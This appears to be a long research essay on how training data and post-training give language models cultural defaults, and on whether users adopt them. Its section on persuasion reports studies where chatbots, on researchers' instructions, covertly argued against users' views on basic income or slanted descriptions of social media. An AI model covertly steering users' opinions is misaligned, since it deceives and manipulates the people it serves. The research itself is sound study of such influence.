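English text is not always American, and it is hard to tell where a page comes from. Web addresses help only a little, because 45% of Common Crawl pages in 2026 are under .com and .net, which anyone can use. European country domains such as .de make up 29.7%, Asian ones 8.9% and African ones 0.6%.

Jesse Dodge and colleagues audited C4, a web corpus that Google built from Common Crawl, in 2021. They looked up where a sample of its pages were hosted and found that 51% were on servers in the United States. India had 3.4% as many pages as the United States, and Nigeria had 0.03% as many, although both countries have tens of millions of English speakers. Some Nigerian newspapers may rent American servers, so the true gap is probably smaller, but hosting is unlikely to explain a gap this large.

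Spelling is a third clue that training data leans American. Nayeem and Rafiei compared 1,813 pairs of American and British spellings in C4, such as "color" and "colour", and found that the American form averaged 75%. Schools and newspapers in India, Nigeria and Australia mostly follow British spelling, so the remaining quarter includes text from those countries as well as Britain.

Sahu and colleagues looked instead at which places pages describe, using a language model to label documents from CulturaX, a multilingual web corpus. Among English documents with cultural content and an identifiable place, 18% were about the United States, 8% about India and 4% about the United Kingdom. A model can therefore learn a good deal about India from English text, though some of that text may be by outsiders, such as a tourist describing an Indian wedding.

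Other languages have dominant countries too. Spain accounted for 32% of the Spanish documents and Mexico for 13%, although Mexico has more than twice Spain's population. Egypt had the largest share of the Arabic documents, at 19%, while Morocco had 6%. This imbalance may be one reason models tend to give one answer for the whole Arab world when asked in Arabic, as described earlier.

Web pages aren't labelled as urban or rural, so evidence about the balance between them has to be indirect. The International Telecommunication Union estimated in 2024 that 83% of people in urban areas used the internet, compared with 48% in rural areas. People offline can't write web pages, though others may write about them. Evidence suggests that filtering also favours towns. In 2022, Suchin Gururangan and colleagues applied a copy of GPT-3's quality filter to American high-school newspapers. The filter gave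 higher scores to papers from larger schools in richer, better-educated and more urban areas. That result covers one filter and one country, and it doesn't measure how little text about farming villages in Bangladesh is in a model's training data.

### What filters remove

Developers don't train on the raw crawl, most of which is menus, advertisements, spam and copies. The order of the steps varies, but a typical pipeline works like this:

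1. A program extracts the main text from each page.
2. A classifier estimates which language the text is in. C4 kept a page only if the classifier was at least 99% sure it was English.
3. Simple rules discard pages that are very short, repetitive or full of placeholder text.
4. A blocklist removes pages that contain certain words or come from certain sites.
5. A second classifier scores how closely each page resembles text the developers consider good, and they discard low scorers.
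6. Another program removes duplicates.

Each step can remove some groups' writing more than others'. C4's filters deleted every page that contained any word from a blocklist of mostly sexual or obscene words. Dodge and colleagues found that pages mentioning gay or lesbian people were among the most likely to be removed. In samples of 50 removed pages for each word, they judged that 36% of those mentioning "gay" and 22% of those mentioning "lesbian" were neither offensive nor sexual. The filters also removed 42% of the text resembling African American English, compared with 6% of the text resembling white American English.

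The models in earlier sections gave more permissive answers on homosexuality than most national averages, although one might expect training on such a corpus to make a model's answers about gay people hostile or at least poorly informed. The blocklist may still have limited the models' information, but their permissive answers are a reason to look for the source of their moral views in other text or in post-training.

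In 2024, Li Lucy and colleagues studied whose web pages are discarded when training data is filtered. They ran ten filters on 10.3 million "about me" pages, on which website owners described their interests, occupations or homes. Some quality filters in effect selected by topic, and some language classifiers failed to recognise English from certain parts of the world. An English page by a Nigerian writer can therefore fail the test for English.

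Newer corpora rely less on lists of forbidden words. FineWeb, Hugging Face's 2024 corpus, blocks known adult sites by address. To make a smaller version, FineWeb-Edu, the company used Llama 3 to grade several hundred thousand pages for educational value, trained a classifier on the grades and used it to discard about 92% of the text. This replaces a crude word filter with one based on a single model's grades. A recipe or a family's account of a funeral may contain a lot of information about local norms and still score badly as school material.

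### Examples, ratings and written principles

Post-training usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers to thousands or millions of prompts. If nearly all the examples that mention a wedding describe the couple's own wishes, the model will learn to discuss weddings that way, regardless of how its pretraining data described them.

Few of the prompts concern culture. Sahu and colleagues labelled 65% of the CulturaX documents as cultural, compared with 12% of the prompts in Dolci, the instruction data for the third version of OLMo. The share was 18% in UltraFeedback, a set of rated answers, and under 1% in OpenThoughts, a set of reasoning problems in which 89% of the prompts are mathematics. Part of this drop, which they call a funnel, comes from their method. They labelled whole web pages but only the prompts in later data, and a long page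 is more likely to mention a custom. They also sampled CulturaX almost evenly across languages, which is far from the mix of languages used to train a real model.

After the examples come ratings. Raters compare two answers to the same prompt, a second model learns to predict their choices, and developers train the main model to earn high predicted scores. This can turn a modest majority into a nearly uniform default. Suppose 60% of raters prefer advice to follow one's own wishes over advice to follow the family's. In the standard method, training multiplies the model's odds of giving the preferred advice by

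(0.6 ÷ 0.4)^(1/β)

where β sets how strongly the training holds the model to its earlier behaviour. If β is 0.1 and the model began with even odds, the odds become about 58 to 1. It would then give the majority's preferred advice 98% of the time, although 40% of raters disagreed. Real training often stops short of this limit, but the direction is the same.

The raters may come from outside the West. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors for InstructGPT, the 2022 forerunner of ChatGPT. Among the 19 who answered a survey, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American. But OpenAI selected the contractors partly for agreeing with its researchers and wrote their instructions, so it was not a Bangladeshi rater's job to represent Bangladeshi opinion. In 2023, Shibani Santurkar and colleagues compared OpenAI's models with American polls and found that the versions trained on human feedback were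 closer to the views of liberal, well-educated and wealthier Americans than the earlier versions were.

Some ratings, such as those in UltraFeedback, come from a language model and can pass on that model's defaults. The PRISM project instead collected ratings from 1,500 people in 75 countries, but its roughly 8,000 conversations are few compared with the data in ordinary post-training.

Written principles give developers more direct control. In the method Anthropic introduced in 2022, a model criticises and rewrites its own answers according to a list of principles, and a model then uses the list to choose between answers. Anthropic's 2023 list drew on sources including the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and Apple's terms of service, and contained instructions to consider non-Western perspectives. Anthropic also trained an experimental model on principles that about 1,000 Americans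 had helped to draft. Pourdavood's results for Claude can't show how much such a list matters, since a finished model also reflects its pretraining, examples and ratings.

Better labelling may help more than extra cultural examples. Sahu and colleagues fine-tuned a small model on only the cultural part of an instruction set. Its score rose by 0.2 points on NormAd, which tests whether a model adapts its judgement of behaviour to a country's norms, and its mathematics score fell by 5. When they trained a model on the full set with labels for each prompt's place, topic and type of cultural content, it scored 8 points higher on NormAd than a model trained on the same set without labels. But it scored a point lower on everyday cultural facts, so the labels probably didn't add knowledge.

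### Which country a model picks

To measure a default directly, Fernandez de Landa and colleagues wrote 1,320 questions about culture that didn't name a country. The questions covered 66 topics, such as which sacred texts people study. The researchers put them to eight models in 24 languages and used GPT-4o mini to identify which countries the answers were about.

The language of the question had the strongest influence on which countries the models mentioned. Countries where that language is official made up between 43% and 78% of mentions, depending on the model. Across all models, the share was lowest for English, at 31%, and highest for Assamese, at 83%. Models also mentioned a wider range of countries when the question was in a language with more text in Common Crawl (a rank correlation of 0.84). They mentioned about four times as many countries and regions in response to questions in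 English as in Amharic.

Among the remaining countries, Japan led in five models, the United States led in two, and the two countries tied in one. This surprised the researchers, who had expected Western countries to lead, as they usually do.

Japan does lead, but by less than the paper's title suggests. Leaving out countries where the language is official removes mentions of the United States in English but keeps Japan's 2,893 English mentions, its largest total in any foreign language. In the 22 languages that are official in neither country, Japan had 10,368 mentions and the United States had 8,782. Each country led in 11 of these languages, with Japan ahead in Chinese, Russian and French, for example, and the United States in Hindi, Korean and Swahili.

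### When the concentration appears

To find out when these preferences arise, the researchers compared versions of OLMo from three stages: before supervised fine-tuning, after it, and after the rest of post-training. Unlike most developers, the Allen Institute for AI publishes its models from all of these stages. The table gives the share of usable answers in English that named each country. Evenness would be 1 if a model named all its countries equally often.

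| Model and stage | Japan | United States | Evenness |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B, pretraining only | 5% | 8% | 0.84 |
| OLMo 2 7B, after fine-tuning | 12% | 49% | 0.63 |
| OLMo 2 7B, finished | 13% | 45% | 0.64 |
| OLMo 3 7B, pretraining only | 5% | 26% | 0.74 |
| OLMo 3 7B, after fine-tuning | 32% | 17% | 0.66 |
| OLMo 3 7B, finished | 37% | 13% | 0.64 |

Evenness fell during supervised fine-tuning in all four OLMo models tested, and later training changed it much less. Refusals in the OLMo models increased at every stage. Supervised fine-tuning made OLMo 2 strongly American and OLMo 3 strongly Japanese, although the same institute built both, so the favoured country evidently depends on details of the training recipe.

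A model's default does not simply match the country that appears most often in its training prompts. Sahu and colleagues found that India appeared most often in the cultural part of Dolci, yet OLMo 3 favoured Japan. The example answers, which they did not label, may explain this. Other language models wrote part of the data, so a tendency to use Japanese examples could pass from one company's model to another's. Nobody has tested this idea, but it would help to explain why models from rival companies make such similar choices.

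The comparison between stages is imperfect because a model fresh from pretraining continues text instead of answering questions. It therefore needed a prompt with worked examples, and even then OLMo 3 gave no usable answer to 46% of the questions. When the researchers gave the same prompt to finished OLMo models, these still leaned towards the United States and Japan, so the prompt is unlikely to explain the whole change.

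### More than one default

Japan's popularity doesn't mean that models have Japanese values. A model can use a Japanese ceremony as a vivid example when asked about tea without answering as if the user lived in Kyoto or shared Japanese views on divorce.

Models also tend to default to the United States when they have to assume where the user lives. In *Location Not Found*, Mor-Lan, Goldman and colleagues (2026) asked 32 models 44 factual questions, such as what the emergency number is, in 12 languages and without naming a country. In languages other than English, half of the answers included the American fact, compared with the 26% expected by coincidence, since some countries share the American answer.

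In 17.5% of responses, the model gave the right local answer but added an unnecessary American one. In answer to a question in Korean, for example, it listed the dialling code for Korea and then the one for the United States. In another 6.5% of responses, the American fact replaced the local one. Asked in French when "the constitution" was signed, one model gave the date of the American constitution.

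Instruction tuning made the American answer more common in every model family that Mor-Lan and colleagues compared. Tuned models listed more possible answers, and the models whose lists grew most also gained the most American answers (a correlation of 0.95). Listing more answers also made the models fairer between countries that share a language. Trying to help everyone by listing more answers can therefore strengthen the American default.

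The evidence from creative writing is more mixed. In *Metaphors We Compute By*, Chang, Qu and Li (2026) had a Gemini model complete sentences such as "Time is like ..." for five named countries and with no country named. Without a named country, its metaphors for death were closer to its American ones than to its Chinese, Indian or Brazilian ones. Its metaphors for success were closer to its Japanese ones, and its metaphors for family were not clearly closer to those for any one country.

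The idea of a single Western default therefore needs qualifying. Models' answers tend to rely on American facts and, as the survey of everyday behaviour showed, on the models' version of American manners. Their answers on moral questions are often closer to north-western European views, and the foreign country they use most often as an example may be Japan.

### Models from China and Russia

If post-training sets much of the default, a developer's country should matter, and results for Alibaba's Qwen models suggest that it does. In figures from Fernandez de Landa and colleagues, instruction tuning pushed Qwen towards China as well as towards Japan and the United States, although they conclude that it pushes models towards the latter two wherever they were built. On the English questions, China appeared in the smallest Qwen2.5 model's answers 32 times before instruction tuning and 310 times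 after, almost as often as Japan (321) and slightly more often than the United States (304). The count rose less in the two larger versions, from 35 to 140 and from 67 to 192. In tuned Llama, Gemma and Mistral models, it was between 18 and 35.

DeepSeek-R1 did not match Chinese opinions especially well in Liu and colleagues' survey comparison, so naming China more often doesn't mean a model shares Chinese opinions. However, *Cultural Representation Bias and Alignment Divergence in Large Language Models* (Kan, He and colleagues, 2026) reports that Western models put autonomy first and Chinese models favour harmony between people. It attributes this difference in values to both pretraining and human feedback. Comparing finished models can't show how much each stage contributed, whereas the OLMo comparison could.

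Eastern and Western models behave similarly on other tasks. *Language Bias under Conflicting Information in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) tested which sources models rely on when texts in different languages contradict each other. Both groups tended to favour Chinese sources and discount Russian ones, and both tendencies were stronger in the Eastern models.

There is much less evidence on Russian models, and neither the study of unnamed countries nor *Location Not Found* included one. The Russian magazine *Профиль* reported in August 2026 that researchers had found GigaChat and YandexGPT, whose post-training takes place in Russia, more accurate about Russian matters than other models. That would fit the Qwen result, but a magazine's summary is not enough to establish how large the difference is or whether it extends to values.

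The language of the question can matter as much as the model's origin. *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?* found that when users name no country, models tend to infer one from the language. For Chinese, the paper attributes this to web text in the language, which mostly discusses institutions in mainland China. A user in Malaysia who asks in Chinese how to register a marriage may therefore get instructions for registering one in Beijing.

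## Whether users move towards the model

Researchers have tested models alone much more often than they have tested whether users adopt a model's assumptions. Some experiments on users measure what people write, and others measure what people say they believe. A change in one doesn't guarantee a change in the other.

### Indian essays with American suggestions

The most direct evidence about culture comes from a writing experiment. Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024), in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, recruited 60 Indians and 58 Americans who had always lived in their own country. Everyone wrote four short texts in English. Three were about a favourite food, public figure and festival, and the fourth was an email asking the boss for two weeks' leave. GPT-4o suggested the next few words to 36 of the Indians and 29 of the Americans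 as they typed, and they could accept a suggestion by pressing tab. The others wrote without help.

The instructions to GPT-4o did not specify a country, so its suggestions reflected its defaults. The first food it suggested to Indians was always pizza or sushi, and the first festival was always Christmas. Even so, about 53% of the text in the Indians' essays came from the model, compared with 42% for the Americans.

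The researchers measured similarity by converting each essay into an embedding, a list of 3,072 numbers that represents its meaning, and calculating the cosine similarity between essays on the same topic. Cosine similarity is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The average similarity between an Indian essay and an American one was 0.48 without AI and 0.54 with it.

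They also trained a simple classifier to predict a writer's country from the embedding. Its accuracy was 90.6% for unaided essays and 83.5% for those written with AI. For the leave emails, which gave writers little reason to mention food or festivals, accuracy fell from 82.9% without AI to 60% with it, compared with 55% for always guessing "Indian". The suggestions therefore seem to have changed the writers' style as well as their subject matter.

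These results don't show which group moved. To find out, the researchers compared each group's AI-assisted essays with the other group's unaided ones. AI brought the Indians' essays closer to the Americans' unaided essays by 0.22 standard deviations, and the Americans' essays closer to the Indians' unaided essays by 0.12. Some of this difference may arise because the Indians used more of the suggested text. The significance tests also treat thousands of pairs of essays as independent, although only 118 people wrote them, so the tests overstate how certain the results are.

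The essays on Diwali illustrate the cultural detail that Indian writers' texts lost with AI help. One person writing without AI described worshipping the goddess Laxmi with family, lighting earthen lamps and worshipping cows. Another, writing with AI, mentioned sweets, new clothes and gifts, and called Diwali a time "filled with happiness and warmth", a phrase that could equally describe Christmas. Because different people wrote the two essays, we can't know what the second writer would have said without help. The second essay also included some local detail, such as lamps and fireworks, although Agarwal and colleagues list firecrackers among the details missing from AI-assisted essays.

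There is less evidence that the suggestions changed what people claimed to like. None of the 24 Indians without AI chose sushi as a favourite food, but 3 of the 36 with AI did. If the suggestions had no effect, the three people who chose sushi would still all be in the AI group about one time in five. The share who chose an Indian public figure was 54% without AI and 44% with it, a difference that could also easily be chance in groups this small.

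### From wording to opinions and decisions

Someone who accepts a stock phrase to finish a paid task sooner may still feel the same about Diwali. Agarwal and colleagues asked about participants' values at the end, but they used the answers to check that Indians and Americans differed, not to test whether the suggestions had changed anyone's values.

A writing assistant can affect opinions, however. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023), 1,506 people wrote a post about whether social media is good for society. The researchers gave some of them an assistant set up to favour one side. The assistant influenced both their posts and the opinions they gave in a survey afterwards. According to *Reactive Writers* (2026), writers often don't notice this kind of influence.

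Views on gender may be harder to move. *When Stereotypes GTG* (2024), which examines gender bias in predictive text, points out that people's implicit biases tend to resist change more than weakly held opinions do.

AI-assisted text could also mislead its readers. *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026) draws on studies in which 2,939 people wrote about their political opinions with and without AI. If readers misjudge what writers think, they may also misjudge what most people in their society think. The Saudi experiment showed that such a mistake can affect whether a husband helps his wife look for work, but nobody has shown that AI-assisted writing has this effect.

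Advice can affect a user's decision without changing their opinions. In *AI Advice Reinforces Traditional Gender Roles*, Born, Curhan and Bowles (2026) asked four models to advise equally qualified job candidates on negotiating an offer. On average, the models recommended salaries $5,820 higher for candidates with male names, with gaps ranging from about $1,600 for Llama 3.3 to $15,900 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. They gave higher priority to remote work and parental leave for women, and to company shares for men. A woman who followed this advice could earn less, but the study tested only the models, so it doesn't show how many women would follow it.

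### Open and covert persuasion

Language models are very good at changing opinions when someone instructs them to. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had British participants rate a policy from 0 to 100, discuss it by text with a person or an AI, and rate it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had chosen the topics and prepared for them. The debaters moved opinion 8.3 points more than a non-political chat did, and AI moved it a further 4.6 points. AI also raised over three times as much money for Save the Children as professional canvassers did.

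Most of AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it can supply. Its replies averaged 294 words, while the debaters' averaged 54 and took about a minute and a half to write. When the researchers limited AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching.

People in these experiments had agreed to discuss a set topic. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, studied people using a chatbot for their own purposes. They paid 3,160 American voters to use a chatbot they had built, and gave them four weeks to get used to it. For the next eight weeks, the chatbot argued against some participants' views on universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. The others used an ordinary version, and some of them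 then had a single openly persuasive conversation about the policy.

The covert arguments moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, and the open conversation moved it by 0.36. In a hypothetical vote on paying everyone $1,500 a month, these effects correspond to shifts of 1 and 21 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval for the 1-point shift runs from -1.6 to 3.7, so the covert arguments may not have changed the vote.

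The effect was weak partly because the chatbot seldom had a chance to bring up basic income. It did so in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the participants it was supposed to persuade never saw it mentioned. But even among people who received a covert argument, the estimated effect was only 0.068 standard deviations. A passing mention in a conversation about something else is evidently much less persuasive than a discussion of the subject.

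### Which kind of persuasion a default resembles

A cultural default resembles the covert arguments because nobody tells the user about it, but the model doesn't need to find an opening for it. A woman who asks whether to leave her job because her husband wants her at home has raised the subject herself, and the whole reply will be about it. Her conversation is more like the open one in that respect.

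It also differs from both because nobody has instructed the model to change her mind. The individualist advice on marriage described earlier mostly supported what the user already wanted, while the 21-point shift came from arguing against people's views. So the model's defaults may strengthen wishes that users already have more often than they create new ones.

A smaller test by Velez and colleagues more closely resembles a language model's default. Before the main experiment, they paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot, which described social media especially positively to half of them and gave the other half a balanced view. The slanted answers moved opinion by 0.168 standard deviations, and 0.101 remained three weeks later. Velez and colleagues consider this test similar to open persuasion because they told people what to discuss. It still represents a default well,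 since people who ask for advice also discuss the subject deliberately.

I suspect a default has an effect of roughly this size on people who ask about the subject and very little on everyone else. The effect could be smaller for marriage, because most people have firmer views on it than on social media. It could be larger if the same assumptions shape a user's conversations for years. In the main experiment, participants whose earlier conversations suggested more openings for covert arguments received over twice as many such arguments but changed their views no more than others. This is somewhat reassuring, but eight weeks is too short to rule out a slow build-up.

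Users may also find a default harder to notice than covert persuasion. Participants who received the covert arguments rated the chatbot as slightly more biased and were less willing to recommend it than participants who used the ordinary version. If all the major chatbots share an assumption about marriage, users have no chatbot without that assumption to compare them with.

### Experiments on gender and sexuality outside the West

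No published experiment outside the West appears to have tested whether an ordinary language-model chatbot changes its users' attitudes to women's work, marriage or same-sex relations. Randomised studies of chatbots in social programmes are "only beginning to emerge", according to Data2X's *When AI Meets the End User*. The most similar trials tested scripted messages or videos designed to change attitudes.

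The largest study, *Effects of digital chatbot on gender attitudes* (De Filippo, Bellatin and colleagues, 2023), recruited 19,643 women aged 18 to 24 in South Africa through Facebook. Some received ChattyCuz, a WhatsApp chatbot presented as an older cousin, which followed a script about power in relationships and gave feedback on users' answers. Others received a recorded drama or basic information about sex, and a control group only answered the researchers' questions. One of the questions was whether it is natural for a man to have other girlfriends while dating someone.

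Four days later, women who had used ChattyCuz held more egalitarian attitudes than the control group by 0.29 standard deviations, and women who had received the drama did by 0.20. After three months, about 55% of the ChattyCuz group reported violence or abuse by a partner in the past month, compared with 62% of the control group. The drama had no clear effect on violence.

Many women dropped out, which makes the result on violence particularly uncertain. Fewer than a fifth of the women assigned to ChattyCuz answered the three-month questions, compared with 38% of the control group. If women in violent relationships were more likely to abandon the chatbot, it would appear to protect against violence even if it had no effect. The attitude result is stronger because 61% of the ChattyCuz group answered those questions, and adjusting for earlier attitudes made little difference to the result.

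*Using Social Media to Change Gender Norms* (Donati, Orozco Olvera and Rao, 2022) tested the effect of sending people in India less than 25 minutes of video through Facebook Messenger. After a week, a humorous fake reality show had shifted knowledge, gender norms and acceptance of violence against women by 0.16 to 0.21 standard deviations, but these effects had weakened after four months. A documentary series with an explicit message had a more lasting effect on public behaviour, with viewers 7.5 percentage points more likely after four months to add a frame opposing violence against women to their profile picture.

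A trial in India could provide better evidence on hidden influence. *Jobs of the Future and Gender Norms in India* (Bhowmick, 2025) is a registered plan to study 1,230 married people who do small paid tasks on their phones, such as reading passages aloud. For a month, two groups of equal size would receive AI-generated material that challenges traditional gender roles, but only one would know its purpose. A third group would receive neutral material. Bhowmick would then record whether men referred their wives for the same work, which is harder to fake than an egalitarian survey answer. The registration listed no results in July 2026.

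The workers' output also helps to train language models in Indian languages, according to *Jobs of the Future and Gender Norms in India*, the project's page on the website of J-PAL, a poverty research centre. Passages meant to change the workers' views could therefore also influence a model's defaults.

None of these trials concerned same-sex relations. An experiment in Uganda tested single messages about LGBT issues from African and Western sources, without a chatbot. Whatever their source, the messages provoked a backlash and did not change beliefs or behaviour. A chatbot that contradicts a strongly held norm might likewise alienate users.

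### Lost variety or new ideas

If users move towards a model's views, some people will see this as a loss of cultural diversity. Agarwal and colleagues describe their results as evidence of "cultural imperialism". They also warn of a feedback loop in which people publish text that follows Western habits and developers train the next models on it. The loss would extend beyond India, since AI suggestions also made the American essays more alike.

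Others will see this as access to ideas that people may freely adopt. A wife whose relatives all expect her to leave her job may know nobody who would suggest keeping it. People also change their minds about gender when they can discuss it. *Dismantling restrictive gender norms in low income countries* describes a randomised trial in Indian schools in which classroom discussions of gender equality reduced students' support for restrictive norms. It would be odd to call this a loss merely because the students' views became more like views elsewhere.

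Each view fits some cases better than others. Nobody persuaded the Diwali writer that warmth matters more than Laxmi, so it is hard to say that the bland essay reflects an idea the writer freely adopted. A woman who hears reasons for keeping her job, weighs them against her family's and finds them convincing has freely adopted an idea. Both views can also be right about the same change, because many free choices in the same direction still leave a society with less variety.

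It matters a great deal whether users know they are hearing one view among several. Researchers could test this by letting people discuss a family dilemma with a chatbot, then telling them which way it leaned and showing them the best case for the other side. If most of those who had changed their minds kept their new opinion, that would support the more hopeful view. If most went back to their old one, the chatbot's influence probably depended on their not knowing its slant.

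## When local norms and human rights conflict

Many of the studies described so far score a model by how closely its answers match national opinion, which is a fair test of what it knows about a country but a poor standard for advice. In the World Values Survey (WVS), 91% of New Zealanders said a man is never justified in beating his wife, compared with 23% of people in Tajikistan. A model that reports the Tajik figure is accurate, but it should not tell a Tajik woman that her husband may sometimes hit her, even though that advice would match local opinion.

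### Five models and four charters

Those survey figures appear in *Should LLMs be WEIRD?* (Zhou, Constantinides and Quercia, 2025), which tests whether models whose answers are less like those of Western populations also give answers less consistent with human rights. The researchers put WVS questions to GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama-3, BLOOM and Qwen. All five are now old (BLOOM dates from 2022), so the scores are weak evidence about current chatbots.

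To measure how Western a model's answers were, one study ranked countries by how closely the answers matched those of their people, then correlated that ranking with whether each country counts as Western. The correlation was 0.28 for GPT-3.5, 0.14 for Qwen and 0.11 for BLOOM. The study repeated this for education, industry, wealth and democracy.

Three of the models (GPT-4, Qwen and BLOOM) then judged every answer against the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and regional charters for Southeast Asia, the Arab states and Africa. An answer counted as a violation if at least two judges found that it conflicted with an article. The table gives the share of answers that did:

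| Model | Universal Declaration | Southeast Asian | Arab | African |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 13.9% | 16.7% | 13.0% | 15.3% |
| GPT-4 | 11.9% | 13.5% | 10.8% | 13.1% |
| Llama-3 | 14.7% | 15.8% | 16.4% | 16.2% |
| Qwen | 14.0% | 13.7% | 15.4% | 15.6% |
| BLOOM | 15.6% | 14.2% | 12.3% | 15.2% |

Zhou and colleagues report that the less Western models, BLOOM and Qwen, were 2% to 4% more likely to violate rights. These figures are percentage-point gaps, and they fit only the comparisons with GPT-4 on the Universal Declaration and the African charter. GPT-3.5, which was at least as Western as GPT-4 on most of the measures, did almost as badly as Qwen on the Declaration and worse than both BLOOM and Qwen on the Southeast Asian charter. GPT-4 did better than the other four models in the table, but the results are weak evidence that becoming less Western makes a model worse on rights.

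A low correlation with Western countries also doesn't mean that a model represents other cultures well. A weak model that answers partly at random won't closely resemble any population, and it will sometimes agree with sexist statements by chance.

The judging has problems too. When asked how often opposition candidates are prevented from running in "this country's elections", GPT-4 and BLOOM answered "fairly often", and the judges counted this as a violation of political rights, even though reporting an abuse isn't the same as approving of it. The judges' verdicts agreed with human ones on 91% of a random sample of 150 answers, but only about one answer in seven was a violation, so a judge that never found any would have been right about 86% of the time.

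Some of the answers were plainly objectionable. Llama-3 and BLOOM agreed with the statement that a man who can't father children is "not a real man". GPT-3.5 and BLOOM agreed that a man should always know where his wife or girlfriend is, so a relatively Western model could also endorse controlling a woman.

The text of a human rights charter may not settle whether same-sex relations are protected. The Universal Declaration forbids discrimination based on sex but does not mention sexual orientation. The United Nations Human Rights Committee decided in 1994 that Tasmania's law against gay sex violated the right to privacy in a later treaty. A model that checks answers against the Declaration also has to use such interpretations.

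### Universal rights and deference to local norms

Defenders of universal rights argue that rights exist to protect people from those with power over them, including relatives, neighbours and a majority of voters. If local approval could cancel a right, the right would not protect the people who most need it. On this view, a chatbot should not endorse prison for gay men, whether in Nigeria or in Sweden.

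Critics answer that "universal" rights had a narrow origin. Much of Africa and Asia was under colonial rule in 1948 and had no vote on the Universal Declaration. Saudi Arabia abstained, partly because of the article on equal rights in marriage. But the history is partly non-Western, since India's delegate, Hansa Mehta, successfully pressed for "all human beings" in place of "all men" in the first article. An idea's origin also doesn't settle whether it is right. Universalists still need an argument for their view, and *Political Morality and Culture*, a review essay on justice across cultures, argues that philosophers typically assume their conception of justice applies everywhere without adequately defending that assumption.

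People who favour deference to local norms can argue that users have to live with the consequences of a chatbot's advice. A wife who defies her in-laws on its recommendation may lose her home and income, while its developer loses nothing. Communities also have a legitimate interest in running their own affairs, and a company in California has no mandate to reform marriage in Bihar.

These are good reasons for a model to take local risks seriously, but not to adopt local moral judgements. It can warn a gay Nigerian about the police and blackmail without agreeing that he has done wrong. It can help a wife work out the consequences of defying her in-laws without telling her to obey them. Deference makes much more sense when users want to follow a custom themselves, for example by accepting an arranged marriage, than when they want help imposing it on someone else, such as a daughter who has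 refused the match.

### Women within minority cultures

A norm that protects a group from outsiders can also protect powerful members from the rest of the group. In the 1990s, *Is Multiculturalism Bad for Women?*, by the political philosopher Susan Moller Okin, described a tension between equality for women and the preservation of disadvantaged cultural groups. Some multiculturalists wanted liberal states to grant such groups special rights. Okin worried that these rights could strengthen men's control over women at home, where the state rarely sees it.

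In *Varied Moral World*, Bhikhu Parekh summarises Okin's remedy as not letting respect for culture become "a shield for sexism" and not letting a group's self-appointed leaders, who are almost always men, be its only spokesmen. Okin also thought that sexist cultures teach women to accept a lower status, so a woman's agreement with a norm may not show that it is harmless. This is plausible, but dangerous for a chatbot to rely on, because it could lead the chatbot to discount what women say whenever they defend a custom.

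Homi Bhabha, in *Liberalism's Sacred Cow*, objected that Okin relied on criminal trials in which defendants blamed their culture, such as cases of kidnap and rape by Hmong men, and so produced "monolithic" portraits of minorities. A model that learned about Hmong marriage mainly from crime reports would describe it with the same distortion. Saskia Sassen, in *Culture Beyond Gender*, replied to Okin that men and women in a minority may both feel oppressed by the surrounding society. Reducing discrimination against the whole group could then help women challenge sexist norms within it.

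Bhabha objects to Okin's evidence and Sassen to her strategy, but neither refutes Okin's practical point about spokesmen, which also applies to AI. A developer that consults "the community" about a model's answers on marriage needs to ask young women separately from their fathers.

### When a rescuer misdescribes people

The anthropologist Lila Abu-Lughod made a related criticism in *Do Muslim Women Really Need Saving?* (2002), written after American politicians had presented the war in Afghanistan partly as a way to liberate women. Many Westerners thought the Taliban had invented the burqa and expected women to throw it off. Abu-Lughod replied that Pashtun women had worn it long before the Taliban, and that some valued it because it let them go out in public while respectably covered. She also argued that attributing Afghan women's troubles to "culture" drew attention away from decades of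 war, in which the United States had armed some of the fighters.

Abu-Lughod argued that people who set out to save a woman often don't ask what she wants, which might be a clinic or an end to the bombing. Abu-Lughod was not defending the Taliban or saying that outsiders should never help. A chatbot can make the mistake Abu-Lughod described by treating a question about headscarves as a plea for escape. Many young Saudi husbands privately supported women's work, so it would be a similar mistake to assume that a Saudi husband must oppose his wife's job.

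Joseph Massad, a scholar of Arab intellectual history, argued in a 2002 essay and in *Desiring Arabs* (2007) that Western gay-rights organisations divide the world into homosexuals and heterosexuals, even though many Arab men who have sex with men don't see this as an identity. He also argued that the organisations' demands for public recognition of a gay identity provoked governments into repressing behaviour that had previously attracted less attention.

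Massad's argument is a useful warning about labels. A man in Cairo who tells a chatbot that he sleeps with men and expects to marry a woman has not said that he is gay, and advice to come out could put him in danger. But as a general account, the argument doesn't adequately account for Arabs who do call themselves gay or lesbian and have founded organisations such as Helem in Lebanon. Treating them as products of Western influence also misdescribes them. And repression is not always the older local tradition. British colonial rulers wrote the ban on gay sex into India's penal code in 1860, and India's Supreme Court struck it down for consenting adults in 2018.

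### Whose norm is local

Deferring to a local norm first requires identifying whose norm it is. Wightman, Bied and De Bie (*People Are Not Just Their Countries*, 2026) compared the answers of ten models with those of 50,116 people in 29 European countries and Israel. They asked each model 47 questions from the European Social Survey, including whether gay couples should have the same right to adopt as straight couples. They then scored how close each person's answers were to each model's, from 0 to 1, using only the questions that all ten models answered.

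A person's country explained between 7.3% (for Mistral Large) and 27.8% (for Claude Opus 4.6) of the variation in these scores. Fifteen social traits, including education, income and religion, together explained about as much as country or somewhat less. Country and traits combined explained between 27.8% and 42.8%, so more than half of the variation remained unexplained for every model.

Sweden was the closest country to the models and Bulgaria the furthest, with an average gap of 0.09 between them. Protestants were closer to the models than Muslims by 0.05, and people living comfortably on their income were closer than those finding it hardest by 0.04. Women were closer than men by only 0.01. Differences in countries' social make-up explained very little of the gaps between them, so country does matter. But a model that adjusted its answers to "Bulgarian values" would still be wrong about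 a great many Bulgarians.

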